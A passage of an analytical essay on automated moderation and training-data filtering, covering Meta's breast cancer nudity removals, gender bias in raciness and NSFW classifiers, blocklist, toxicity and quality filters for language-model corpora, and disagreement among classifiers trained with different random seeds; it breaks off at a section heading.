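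Now suppose the classifier can also detect the words "breast cancer", which appear in 15 of the health posts and 5 of the others. Only a quarter of the pictures with these words break the rule, so all 20 stay up. The five health posts without the words still come down.

The Board thought Facebook's system had failed to recognise the words. Meta's *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity* denies this. It says the models did use text on images, but had few breast cancer posts to learn from, and that some people mentioned cancer to get pornography past the filter. In the example, if 60 violating posts carry the words instead of 5, the probability that a picture with the words is violating rises from 25% to 80%. That is too low for automatic removal but too high to ignore, so it makes sense to have a person review such pictures.

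The classifier may therefore have lacked the input or given it too little weight. Outsiders can't tell which, just as they couldn't trace the causes of Perspective's scores. In either case, the designers could have addressed the problem, for example by collecting more breast cancer posts for training, as Meta later promised to do.

Meta also said that it typically automates removals only when the software is at least as accurate as its reviewers. This standard is a weak safeguard for rare exceptions such as the health posts. Reviewers who misjudged 3% of every kind of picture would be less accurate overall than the hypothetical classifier, but on average they would remove fewer than one of the 20 health posts.

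### What changed afterwards

The Board's recommendations, unlike its rulings on posts, are not binding. It asked the company to:

- get better at detecting text on images
- tell users which specific rule they had broken and whether software had made the decision
- guarantee that a person would hear appeals against automated nudity removals
- audit a representative sample of automated removals and publish how many decisions human reviewers reversed

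It also wanted clearer rules for Instagram, whose guidelines allowed photos of mastectomy scars and breastfeeding but didn't mention breast cancer awareness. The removal notice cited only those guidelines, so the user could not have learned from it that an exception existed.

Meta rewrote the guidelines, and in July 2021 it introduced better detection of breast cancer context from text. According to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*, between 25 February and 27 March 2023 this sent to human review 2,500 posts that the system would previously have removed. That is about 80 a day, in a period well outside the October campaign. The Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) gives another Meta figure, 1,000 posts between 21 March and 18 April 2023, and also mentions a new classifier for health content. The Oversight Board's *2023 Annual Report* (2024)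 adds the two figures to get 3,500, although the periods overlap by a week. Meta did not report how many of these posts its reviewers left up or how many health posts the software still removed, so the figures don't give an error rate.

Meta declined to guarantee human review of appeals, saying that reviewers already handle most of them when they have the capacity. It said it already carried out the audit but published no evidence of this.

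Meta continued to make these mistakes. The Oversight Board's *Breast Self-Exam* concerns an animated video that a woman posted on Facebook in 2014 to teach other women to check their breasts. Meta removed it nine years later. In October and November 2024, the company wrongly removed another fifteen breast cancer posts, which included drawings of symptoms, photos of mastectomy scars and personal stories. It restored them all once the Board asked about them. Several had captions or hashtags such as #breastcancer, so the context was available as text. The Board doesn't specify whether software or people decided to remove the posts. If software did, detecting the words was evidently not enough for it to apply the exception.

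### Raciness scores

Judging how suggestive a picture is depends much more on the viewer than judging whether it shows a nipple. Some companies also sell scores for suggestiveness. Google Cloud calls its version "racy" and lists "skimpy or sheer clothing" and "lewd or provocative poses" among its signs, so somebody has to decide which clothes are skimpy and which poses are lewd.

The Pulitzer Center's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023) republishes a Guardian investigation by Mauro and Schellmann. They tested tools from Google, Microsoft and Amazon on hundreds of photos of men and women in underwear, exercising or having medical examinations. The tools rated women as more suggestive than men in comparable pictures. For a US National Cancer Institute photo of a breast examination, Google's tool gave its highest raciness score, Microsoft's gave 82% confidence that the image was sexually explicit,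 and Amazon's labelled it "explicit nudity".

Mauro then posed for photographs himself. The table shows Microsoft's raciness scores for these and for two pictures of people in underwear.

| Picture | Raciness score |
|---|---|
| Two women in underwear | 96% |
| Two men in underwear | 14% |
| Mauro, bare-chested in long trousers | under 22% |
| Mauro in a bra | 97% |
| Mauro with a bra held next to him | 99% |

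The last three rows are the best evidence in the investigation because they show the same man as the bra changes. The wider comparison is weaker because the journalists chose the pictures and the article gives no error rates for the full set. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that initial results did not suggest more false positives for women than for men. Google said that the area was complex and that it kept improving its classifiers. Amazon replied that its service only returns labels for human moderators to evaluate and doesn't decide what is appropriate.

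Amazon's reply leaves the decision to customers, who may act on a score without telling the people it affects. On LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, the picture of the women in underwear got 8 views in an hour and the one of the men got 655. Two posts can differ in reach for many reasons, and LinkedIn did not confirm that it used the raciness score. But if a score does cost a post most of its audience, the person who posted it has no removal notice to appeal against. Bec Wood, an Australian photographer of pregnancy and breastfeeding, told the journalists that she now hides nipples in her pictures because she is afraid of losing the Instagram account her business depends on.

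#### How the score absorbs a view of women

Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, suggested to the journalists that the people who labelled the training photos were probably straight men, who might see a man exercising as fitness and a woman exercising as racy. The labellers might also have come from a more conservative culture. Both are guesses, because the companies had not disclosed who the labellers were. But if labellers judge photos this way, a classifier trained on their labels will learn to do the same.

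The picture of the bra held next to Mauro suggests another possible cause. Few labellers would find it racier than a picture of a man wearing the bra. If most bras in the training photos appeared in lingerie or pornographic pictures, the network could have learned to treat bras as a sign of racy content, even if every label was reasonable. Perspective learned to treat "gay" as a sign of toxicity in much the same way. More varied labellers would help with Mitchell's problem, but fixing this one would require more training pictures of bras in ordinary settings.

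Sometimes the written instructions treat men and women differently. Hive's *Visual Moderation*, a guide from a company that sells image classifiers, puts visible female nipples in its explicit category and shirtless men in its milder "suggestive" one. Customers can also buy separate scores for bras, miniskirts and cleavage, but male cleavage doesn't count. Hive labels a collage by the most explicit picture in it, so the Brazilian post would count as explicit whatever its title. In the labelling guide for *SafeVision* (2025), an image filter, the "Sexy" class has a clause, applied only to women, about covering the naked body with one's hands. A labeller who follows these guides carefully will produce unequal labels even without holding any particular view of women.

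A written exception for one category may also not carry over to another. Robinson (2016) explained in *Filtering inappropriate content with the Cloud Vision API* that Google had trained its "adult" classifier not to flag medical or educational nudity. Google added the "racy" category later, and the breast examination photo got its highest score there. A customer who filters on "racy" can therefore remove medical pictures that the "adult" classifier is supposed to leave alone.

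### A larger audit

Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, tested three freely available NSFW ("not safe for work") classifiers on existing photo collections that they treated as safe. The table shows how often each classifier wrongly flagged pictures from a collection of 11,106 web images.

| Classifier | Pictures of women | Pictures of men |
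|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN, trained on sexual and other images from the web | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| CLIP-classifier, published with a large image dataset | 18.5% | 0.7% |
| CLIP-distance, the safety check in the image generator Stable Diffusion | 5.5% | 4.1% |

The gaps were smaller in a second collection, where the CLIP-classifier flagged 5.1% of women and 0.8% of men and CLIP-distance treated them almost equally. Perhaps the women in the first collection were more often lightly dressed, which would explain part of the difference but can't easily explain all of it. Leu and colleagues mapped which parts of a picture most influenced the CLIP-classifier and found that it was usually the face. In one picture, a woman's face had the most influence although the man beside her was showing much more skin.

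CLIP-distance, which compares each picture with 17 concepts that its makers have not disclosed, also flagged sausages and doughnuts. Leu and colleagues could not measure how much pornography the classifiers missed, partly because collecting it raises ethical problems. They still consider such filters necessary.

These errors can also distort research. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) used an NSFW detector to measure how often image generators sexualise women, but acknowledges that such detectors may flag women more often than men.

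### Buying a standard from a vendor

The social network Bluesky buys scores from Hive and turns them into labels with fixed thresholds. For example, it labels a picture as pornography if Hive's score for sexual activity is at least 0.90. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes these rules, one of which applies the "nudity" label if a picture scores high enough for male nudity, female nudity or undress. Hive counts nipples as nudity only for women, so this distinction between men and women can pass into Bluesky's labels without anyone at Bluesky writing it down.

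Majumdar and colleagues also checked 1,000 random posts by hand for nudity and other harms, and judged 27 unsafe. Bluesky's system, which includes human moderators, had flagged no safe posts but had caught only 12% of the unsafe ones. The best general-purpose AI model they tested, given the text, the images and a detailed policy, caught 67% of the unsafe posts, but only 55% of the posts it flagged were unsafe. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's system.

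However, the two systems make about the same number of mistakes. Bluesky's system missed about 24 unsafe posts, while the model missed about 9 and wrongly flagged about 15 safe ones. Switching to the model would make sense only if missing an unsafe post is worse than wrongly flagging a safe one. Bluesky allows adult content if it carries a label, so a false positive there may do less harm than on Instagram, where it can get a post removed.

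### Faults of the rule and faults of the classifier

A classifier that applied Facebook's rule perfectly would have left the Brazilian post up. It would also have removed an ordinary photo of a topless woman and kept one of a topless man, a difference that better software can't correct because it comes from the rule itself.

The Oversight Board dealt with this in two cases about a transgender and non-binary couple who had posted bare-chested pictures of themselves with their nipples covered. Meta admitted it had removed the posts by mistake, but the Board still found fundamental problems in the policies, including internal guidance on sexual solicitation that was far broader than the public version. It concluded that the nudity rules created greater barriers for women, trans and non-binary people, and asked for criteria that don't discriminate by sex or gender.

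The two kinds of fault can make each other worse. If only female nipples are banned, an inaccurate nipple detector harms mostly women. The Board made this argument in the breast cancer case. Monteiro, Martins and colleagues (2021) likewise argued in *InternetLab's comment on Oversight Board case 2020-004-IG-UA* that the removal was not an isolated incident and reflected a failing of the policy.

### When caution makes sense

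Some services have good reasons to accept many false positives. A children's app that hides a breast cancer picture from an eight-year-old does little harm, while showing pornography to the child may do a lot. An app store may also remove a social network that lets through too much pornography. Robinson suggested that Google's more cautious customers review every picture rated "possible" or higher, and that those who mainly want to avoid false positives remove only pictures rated "very likely". Cautious services can still consider context. *KidsNanny* (2026), a child-safety system, combines image classification with text recognition and reasoning about context.

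Facebook defended its nudity rule partly as a way to stop child abuse images and intimate pictures shared without consent. Suppose a platform considers missing such a picture 49 times as bad as wrongly removing an acceptable one. The formula then gives a threshold of 1/50, or 0.02. In the earlier example, the pictures with the words "breast cancer" had a 25% chance of breaking the rule, so they would all come down. For ordinary adult nudity, the platform might consider the two mistakes equally bad and set the threshold at 0.5, which would leave those pictures up.

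The Board accepted that child abuse and non-consensual images may require fast automated removal. But Facebook already had separate rules against both, and the Board told it to enforce those rather than over-enforce the nudity rule, and to allow appeals in every case. The rule against non-consensual images is harder to enforce automatically, because a photo taken or shared without consent can look exactly like one that the person was happy to publish. A classifier needs other information to tell them apart, such as a report from the person in the picture. Until it has that information, a platform can hide a doubtful picture while someone checks, but the check has to be quick. The Brazilian user got the post back in December, after Pink October had ended.

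## Filters that choose the training text of language models

Like filters on social media, the filters that choose training text for language models can block material about breast cancer. Developers train these models on huge amounts of web text, much of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The archive contains a lot of text that few developers would want a model to learn from, such as pornography, hate speech, stray computer code and privacy policies copied across many sites. Developers therefore filter the pages before training and keep only those that pass.

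Developers use three main kinds of filter. A blocklist removes pages that contain a banned word or come from a banned site. A toxicity filter removes pages that get a high score from a tool such as Perspective. A quality classifier keeps the pages that look most like text the developers consider good. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) tested seven filters on sentences that name people in samples of English web pages. Perspective removed about 0.1% of the mentions, a well-known blocklist removed between 1.6% and 4.2%, and one of the quality classifiers removed up to 45%.

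### Blocklists

That blocklist was used to filter C4, a collection of web text from April 2019 that Google used to train a family of models called T5. C4 excludes every page that contained any word on the blocklist, a public list of "bad" words. The list was first used to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, where a false positive removes one suggestion rather than an entire page of training text.

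Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the list. The list removed 30 million of 395 million pages, or 7.6%, but 21% of the words. The removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the rest, presumably because a long page is more likely to contain a listed word. Dodge and colleagues also sorted 100,000 removed pages into groups by vocabulary. Only 31% of these pages fell into largely sexual groups, while other groups dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's samples, the most frequent match was "dick", which is also a man's name.

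Among pages that mention an identity, the list was most likely to remove those about sexual orientation. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 and found that 22% of the pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were harmless. Several discussed same-sex relationships or marriage. Most of these pages were rightly removed, but the list also removed a good deal of ordinary writing about gay people's lives.

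The list also removed 42% of the pages that a dialect detector classified as African American English and 32% of those it classified as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for English typical of white writers. The detector was trained on tweets and performs poorly on web pages. For *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three native speakers of African American English checked some of its classifications in C4. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the pages that the detector rated 50–60% likely to contain it, but in only 23% of those rated above 90%. Many of the pages without these features were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne. The 42% therefore includes both dialect and other text. However, *Data Caricatures* also used a separate tool that detects the dialect's grammar, such as "he running" for "he is running", and every feature it detects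 became rarer after the blocklist was applied. An audit could avoid guessing at dialect by using what website owners say about themselves, as *AboutMe* (2024) does.

Dodge and colleagues recommended giving up word lists, and several newer collections block sites instead. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) combines a list of 4.6 million blocked domains with a score for suspicious words in a page's address, weighted by severity. *FineWeb2* (2025) still starts from a list of adult sites. Site lists don't remove a medical page just because it uses one listed word, but they are also borrowed from other sources and can block harmless sites. The list in *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) is normally used to control what pupils can open on school computers. In *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024), the developers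 say they preferred to catch as many bad sites as possible, so their list includes many harmless ones.

### Toxicity scores

For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind used Perspective to filter C4 a second time. They made three versions by removing pages that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the collection respectively, and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each. Only 0.6% of C4's pages score 0.5 or more, so the strictest filter removed about 130 pages for every page that scored that high.

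The strictest filter reduced the model's chance of producing at least one toxic text (by Perspective's score) in 25 attempts to continue a harmless prompt from 44%, without a filter, to 17%. Human raters also found the filtered models less toxic. Speakers of African American English shared in the benefit. When the prompts were in that dialect, the raters' average toxicity score fell from 0.11 to 0.02, on a scale where 1 means that everyone objects.

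A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next word of a text. After the strictest filtering, the model predicted web text about as badly as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Loss rose more for tweets in African American English than for tweets typical of white users, and more for sentences about actresses than for sentences about male actors. The unfiltered model had predicted the sentences about actresses and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412.

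Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, took an already trained model, GPT-2, and made it less toxic by further training or by steering its output. They compared harmless tweets in African American English with versions of the same tweets in white-aligned English, so they did not need a dialect detector. They measured perplexity, $e^{\text{loss}}$, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the African American English tweets as on the white-aligned versions. Under the strongest steering, it was almost 400 times as high. That setting is extreme, but people who compared the models' continuations of half-finished tweets found a similar gap at ordinary settings, where the detoxified models went off topic more when the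 tweet was in African American English.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the toxicity labels, which came from Jigsaw's Civil Comments data and so carried the biases described in earlier sections. Their experiment didn't filter the text that a model first learns from. Hartmann and colleagues cite it as evidence about such filtering, but the DeepMind experiment tests that filtering more directly.

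### Quality classifiers

A quality classifier needs no annotators. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the one that OpenAI had described for GPT-3:

1. They collected reference texts in equal amounts from Wikipedia, a large set of books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times.
2. They collected the same total amount of random text from Common Crawl as a contrast.
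3. They trained a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart by their words, which it did with 92% accuracy.
4. They used its estimate of the chance that a new page belongs to the reference set as the page's quality score.

Developers then favour pages with high scores. Nobody judges whether each page is good. The label records only where a text came from, so whoever picks the reference texts defines quality. Reddit users' upvotes supplied a third of that definition. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were men and 59% were aged 18 to 29.

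The contrast text matters too. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that an ideal classifier of this kind would give a page the score

$$s = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{p_{\text{ref}}+p_{\text{web}}}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ and $p_{\text{web}}$ are how common such pages are in the reference set and on the ordinary web. The shares in this table are invented.

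| Kind of page | Share of reference set | Share of ordinary web | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics lecture | 2% | 0.1% | 0.95 |
| News report | 10% | 5% | 0.67 |
| Personal diary | 3% | 12% | 0.20 |

The reference set contains more diaries than physics lectures, but diaries get the lowest score because they are so common on the web. A writing style that ordinary people often use online lowers a page's score even if it also appears in the reference texts.

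#### Whose school newspaper scores well

Gururangan and colleagues ran their copy of the filter on 910,000 articles from the online newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Articles from richer, more urban and better-educated areas tended to score higher. Each effect was small, but they add up. Doubling local house prices, for example, was associated with one extra point out of 100. Going by the published estimates, articles from a school in an entirely urban county where 60% of adults have degrees would score about 11 points higher on average than articles from a school in an entirely rural county where 20% do and homes cost a quarter as much.

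These characteristics explained only 14% of the variation between schools, and the subject of an article made a bigger difference. An opinion piece about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points more than one about food, so an article on national politics from a poor rural district could easily outscore one on food from a rich suburb. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered an article's score by 5 points.

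The filter's scores also correlated poorly with other measures of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same. Among 12,100 essays from an English exam, the exam question predicted the filter's score far better than the essay's mark did. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored below amateur fan fiction. These results are unsurprising for a filter that measures resemblance to Wikipedia, books and popular links, and they are a problem mainly for people who take the word "quality" literally.

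### Labels from another language model

Many developers now use a language model's scores to decide what counts as good text. To build FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, the company Hugging Face used Meta's Llama 3 to score 450,000 pages from 0 to 5. Running Llama 3 over the whole web would have cost too much, so Hugging Face trained a much smaller classifier to predict the scores. It kept pages that scored at least 3. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a model trained partly on this collection, reports that the filter removed about 92% of the original text.

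Hugging Face made its main value choices in the instructions it gave Llama. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reuses these instructions for other languages. Llama had to rate how useful a page would be for teaching "from primary school to grade school levels". For full marks, a page must be free of "any non-educational or complex content". A clear court judgment can therefore lose a point for being difficult, which someone building a legal assistant may not want.

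Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much the scores depend on presentation. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the effect on two similar classifiers from the chip company Nvidia was larger. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and just over 7% of pages went from rejection to acceptance, which is a large share for a filter that normally accepts less than a tenth of the text.

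A higher score after rewriting isn't necessarily a mistake, because the instructions reward clear organisation and a tidier page may be easier to learn from. Llama's scores are harder to defend against the team's other finding, that students who followed the same instructions scored 100 pages an average of 0.77 points lower. Those were pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap is probably smaller for typical pages. But the small classifier was trained on Llama's scores, so it can't correct them where they are too high.

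FineWeb-Edu also contains very little African American English. Deas and colleagues found it in 0.0009% of the pages, about a thirtieth of its share in FineWeb, the larger collection from which Hugging Face selected them. Both figures depend on the unreliable dialect detector, so part of the drop may come from removing lists of rappers' names that the detector mistook for the dialect. In a wider test, 13 of 16 filters gave lower scores to text in the dialect than to text typical of white writers. This result is also uncertain, because the test used pages for which the detector was at least 80% confident, and in C4 the native speakers had found the dialect in fewer than a third of such pages.

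Filters built for English can also work poorly on other languages. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) found that the FineWeb-Edu classifier's scores didn't carry over well to Portuguese, so it used GPT-4o to label 120,000 Portuguese pages. The prompt asked about educational value because, according to the paper, a language model labels inconsistently when asked about "text quality" in general. The web also differs from language to language, and *propella-1* (2026) warns that one threshold may be too strict for some languages and too lenient for others.

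### Marking its own work

Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used Perspective to filter training text and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Some researchers also used its scores as labels to train new toxicity classifiers, then tested those classifiers against Perspective. When researchers use Perspective for both training and testing, a model can score well by repeating Perspective's errors.

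Suppose an unfiltered model writes 1,000 passages, of which 20 are abusive and 40 are harmless remarks about gay people. The tool flags 15 of the abusive passages and 20 of the harmless ones, giving a toxicity rate of 3.5%. The developers then filter the training text with the same tool and train the model again. If the new model writes nothing that the tool would flag, the rate falls to zero. The model still writes the five abusive passages that the tool can't recognise, and the loss of half the harmless remarks about gay people counts as an improvement.

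In a DeepMind experiment, Welbl and colleagues filtered strongly for toxicity, and human raters judged most of the passages that still had Perspective scores above 0.75 to be harmless. Of the passages from the most strictly filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay". Lowering the scores further might have removed little except harmless text. The researchers had chosen Perspective to filter the training text because it best matched the automatic test. They used a separate classifier to filter the model's output so that Perspective would not both filter and grade it. But they trained that classifier on Civil Comments too, so it probably shared some of Perspective's errors. The human ratings were a better check, and they confirmed that much of the improvement was real.

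### Why developers filter anyway

Filtering makes models better at the tasks developers test them on. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study from Apple, selected web pages that resembled questions from standard benchmarks. Models trained on these pages matched models trained on unfiltered text with about a fifth of the computing power.

At least some of the benefit of selecting pages that resemble benchmarks is general. When the Apple team selected pages that resembled 39 other benchmarks, the resulting models still matched or beat those trained with earlier methods on the standard ones. Selecting pages to match the standard benchmarks gave the best results on those benchmarks but worse results on a broader range of tasks. This selection is similar to teaching to the test, and the study acknowledges that developers generally do a version of it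 when they try a filter, look at the benchmark results and adjust. The best degree of filtering also depended on model size. Small models did best when trained on the top 3% of the text and much larger ones on about the top 30%, which weakens the case for very strict filters as models grow.

Toxicity filters reduce abuse, and other filters can remove private details that a model might otherwise repeat. A quality classifier cannot replace either kind of filter. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, a classifier that used Wikipedia as its reference kept 85% of all sentences but about 90% of the harmful ones. Dodge and colleagues thought C4 probably still contained personal information after all its filtering.

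Developers can also reply that every collection of text is selected in some way, and Gururangan and colleagues agree. About half of C4's pages came from computers in the United States, while India, with tens of millions of English speakers, supplied 3.4% as many pages as the United States. Removing the filters would not correct that imbalance. Most of the filters that Deas and colleagues tested gave higher scores to transcripts of everyday African American speech than to song lyrics or tweets in the dialect, but few such transcripts exist online, so a developer who wants a model to understand the dialect would have to collect them.

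### What would show harm to users

Removing a page harms nobody if the model learns the same thing from other pages. To show that a filter causes harm, researchers would need to train two models on equal amounts of text, one filtered and one unfiltered, and then give both the further training that a finished chatbot gets. The further training matters because *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that it reduces but does not eliminate the effects of filtering. People from the affected group would then ask both models their own questions, as would other users. If the filtered model misunderstood the group more often than the unfiltered model did, and this difference was larger than for other users, the filter would have harmed the group.

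The test should focus on whether a model understands the dialect. Deas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which African American users preferred chatbots that wrote in mainstream English, so a model that never writes in the dialect may suit them. Xu and colleagues worry that speakers would have to change how they write to be understood. This is plausible, but they had raters judge GPT-2's continuations of tweets and did not observe anyone asking a chatbot for help.

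Loss is a poor substitute for such a test. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter on a model's output accepts every kind of text at least a fraction $\epsilon$ of the time, it can raise the loss per token (a word or part of a word) by at most $-\ln(\epsilon)/n$ for a text of $n$ tokens. If such a filter rejected 99 of every 100 passages about actresses, users would hardly ever see one, yet the loss on passages of 100 tokens would rise by at most $\ln(100)/100$, or about 0.05. By comparison, the strictest training filter raised the loss by 0.17 even on the least toxic pages. A large gap in loss between groups is therefore a warning sign, but a small gap does not show that the filter treats the groups alike.

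### Omissions without notice

When a training filter drops a web page, the page stays online and its author is not told, unlike the Brazilian Instagram user, who knew that the post had been removed and eventually got it back. Even if the author could appeal, restoring one page among hundreds of millions would make no noticeable difference to a model. Any harm comes from losing many similar pages at once, and it affects the model's users, most of whom wrote none of those pages.

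Website owners can keep a page out of future collections by telling crawlers to stay away, but they can't make a developer include a page. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that more than 20% of the FineWeb-Edu text collected before 2024 came from pages that website owners had since closed to Common Crawl.

Outsiders who audit these filters depend on what developers publish. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) describes a search index that covers parts of FineWeb2 and can find slurs that got past the filters. Finding what the filters removed also requires the unfiltered text. Dodge and colleagues could do this for C4 because they had both versions, which they released for others to study. Such openness has become less common. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on language models and found that most developers don't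 release the code for their filters. They list GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 among the models whose reports don't mention filtering training text for harmful content.

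## Equally accurate classifiers that remove different posts

Even if a developer published a classifier's labels, training code and threshold, nobody could give a reason for the choice of random seed, the setting that determines which random numbers are used to train a neural network. The seed usually fixes some of the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples. Two engineers who run the same code on the same data with different seeds get two classifiers that are about equally accurate but make some different mistakes.

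Suppose a platform tests two such classifiers on 100 posts, and each is right about 90 of them. They disagree about a post only when exactly one of them is wrong. If they make the same ten mistakes, they never disagree, and if their mistakes don't overlap, they disagree about 20 posts. The platform can't use accuracy to choose between them, but its choice can decide what happens to as many as 20 posts.

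*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) named this problem and proved a general version of the limit. If a model's error rate on a dataset is $R$, another model whose error rate is at most $\epsilon$ higher can disagree with it on at most $2R+\epsilon$ of the cases. A less accurate model therefore leaves more room for disagreement, and so does a larger number of competing models. In one constructed example, four models are each right on 75 of 100 cases, any two of them disagree on 50, and all four agree on none.

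The problem also affects models simpler than neural networks. Marx and colleagues studied linear models that predict which defendants will reoffend. Switching from the best model to one that was only 1% less accurate could change the prediction for over 17% of people, and 44% of people would get a different prediction from at least one model within that 1% margin.

### Training the same classifier forty times

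In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) measured how the random seed affects toxicity classifiers. They compared eight popular free classifiers and chose the two best, one trained on the machine-written sentences in ToxiGen and the other on comments that Jigsaw released for its competitions. They retrained the ToxiGen classifier 40 times and the Jigsaw classifier 20 times, changing only the seed. They kept the 35 ToxiGen and 18 Jigsaw versions that performed about as well as the published originals.

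They then ran the copies on four collections of toxic and harmless posts. The table shows how often at least two copies disagreed about a post, and how often a pair of copies disagreed on average.

| Test posts | ToxiGen copies: any two disagree | ToxiGen copies: average pair | Jigsaw copies: any two disagree | Jigsaw copies: average pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 28.6% | 6.8% | 15.4% | 4.3% |
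| DynaHate | 34.1% | 8.4% | 21.8% | 6.0% |
| Social Bias Frames | 35.7% | 8.7% | 24.4% | 7.2% |
| HateXplain | 31.9% | 8.0% | 29.6% | 8.5% |
| All four | 34.2% | 8.4% | 23.9% | 6.9% |

Gomez and colleagues calculate that when the ToxiGen copies disagreed about a post, the average split was 14% to 86%, or about five copies against thirty. Their comparison of the copies to judges who flip a coin in 34% of cases therefore overstates the randomness, since a coin would divide the copies evenly. A platform that picked one copy at random would go against the majority of copies on about 5% of all posts, which is still a lot of posts on a large network.

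The figures are also higher than they would be in an ordinary feed, because the team chose test collections that are hard for classifiers. Each published original was right only 57% to 68% of the time outside its own training collection, and by the formula above, classifiers that inaccurate can disagree on many posts. However, the team varied only the seed. A real developer also chooses a network design, a training set and dozens of settings, any of which could change individual decisions.

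The copies disagreed more often about posts targeting some groups than others. The ToxiGen copies made conflicting decisions on 35% of posts aimed at LGBTQ people, compared with about 30% of posts attacking women or men. The Jigsaw copies disagreed about racist posts more than twice as often as about misogynist and misandrist ones. ToxiGen contains about the same number of examples for each group, which may be why its copies treated the groups more evenly.

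The copies disagreed more often about posts that had divided the annotators, even though they had learned only from the majority's labels. But they also disagreed about many posts that the annotators had all labeled the same way. Some of that unanimity is luck, since ToxiGen and HateXplain have only three annotators per post. If 80% of people would call a post toxic, three annotators will all agree about half the time.

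The choice between vendors may matter much more than the seed. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) sent more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups to seven moderation systems and language models. Mistral's moderation service gave one set of hateful sentences about "woke people" an average score of 0.943, while OpenAI's gave the same set 0.417. The companies define their scores differently, so this gap doesn't measure a difference in removals. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) finds a similar effect without any retraining. Differently structured prompts can give a language model about the same overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions.

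### What to tell the person who posted

If one of the 35 copies removes a post that the other 34 would have left up, a full explanation of the removal has to mention the random seed, and no one can justify choosing one seed over another. Gomez and colleagues argue that such a removal is unfair even if the decision is right, because restrictions on speech should follow from rules. They base this on an international human rights treaty, which they acknowledge doesn't directly bind companies.

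The strength of the user's complaint seems to depend on the post. If the post is plainly a threat, the platform can cite its rule, and the user can object only that another classifier might have missed it. A driver caught speeding because the police happened to be out that day has much the same complaint. If the post is plainly harmless, removing it is a mistake regardless of how it happened. The random seed used in training matters most for posts that the rule doesn't clearly settle, because the platform has no other ground for its decision.

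#### Voting among classifiers

Gomez and colleagues point to a proposal by Black and colleagues to let several equally good classifiers vote. This works well when most seeds lead to the same verdict. If 14% of seeds would produce a classifier that removes a certain post, a platform has a 14% chance of removing it with one classifier, but only about a 0.4% chance with a majority vote among nine. If 45% of seeds would lead to removal, the vote lowers the chance only to 38%.

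Voting also leaves shared mistakes in place. On ToxiGen's own test posts, the copies were wrong about 15% of the time, and an average pair disagreed on 6.8% of posts. If two copies each make 15 mistakes in 100 posts and disagree on about 7, they share 11 or 12 mistakes. Adding more seeds can't correct those, because every copy learned from the same labels. For the same reason, agreement among all 35 classifiers isn't independent confirmation that a decision is right, though a user who hears about it might think so.

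#### Sending disputed posts to people

If the copies disagree about a post that people would find easy to judge, a reviewer can settle it quickly and explain why. If people would also disagree, the outcome depends on who reviews the post instead of on the random seed. This is still an improvement, because a reviewer can cite a rule and answer an objection.

If a platform had people review every post on which two copies disagreed, they would have to review a third of the posts in this test, so it would need to select the posts with the closest votes. It could also predict which posts people will disagree on. *Venire* (2024), a system that refers difficult cases to a panel of moderators, made such predictions for the survey that Chen and Lee later used. It found about 45% of the comments that people disagreed on, and 64% of those it selected were disputed.

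Human review also depends on staffing. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulated a system in which software selects tweets for people to judge. At the staffing levels platforms report, the system meaningfully reduced exposure to hate speech in English, French and German but left Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese "effectively unmoderated". Language models may not be able to fill the gap, because Alipour and colleagues tested several against Reddit moderators' decisions and found that borderline trolling remained a blind spot.

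### How software explains a score

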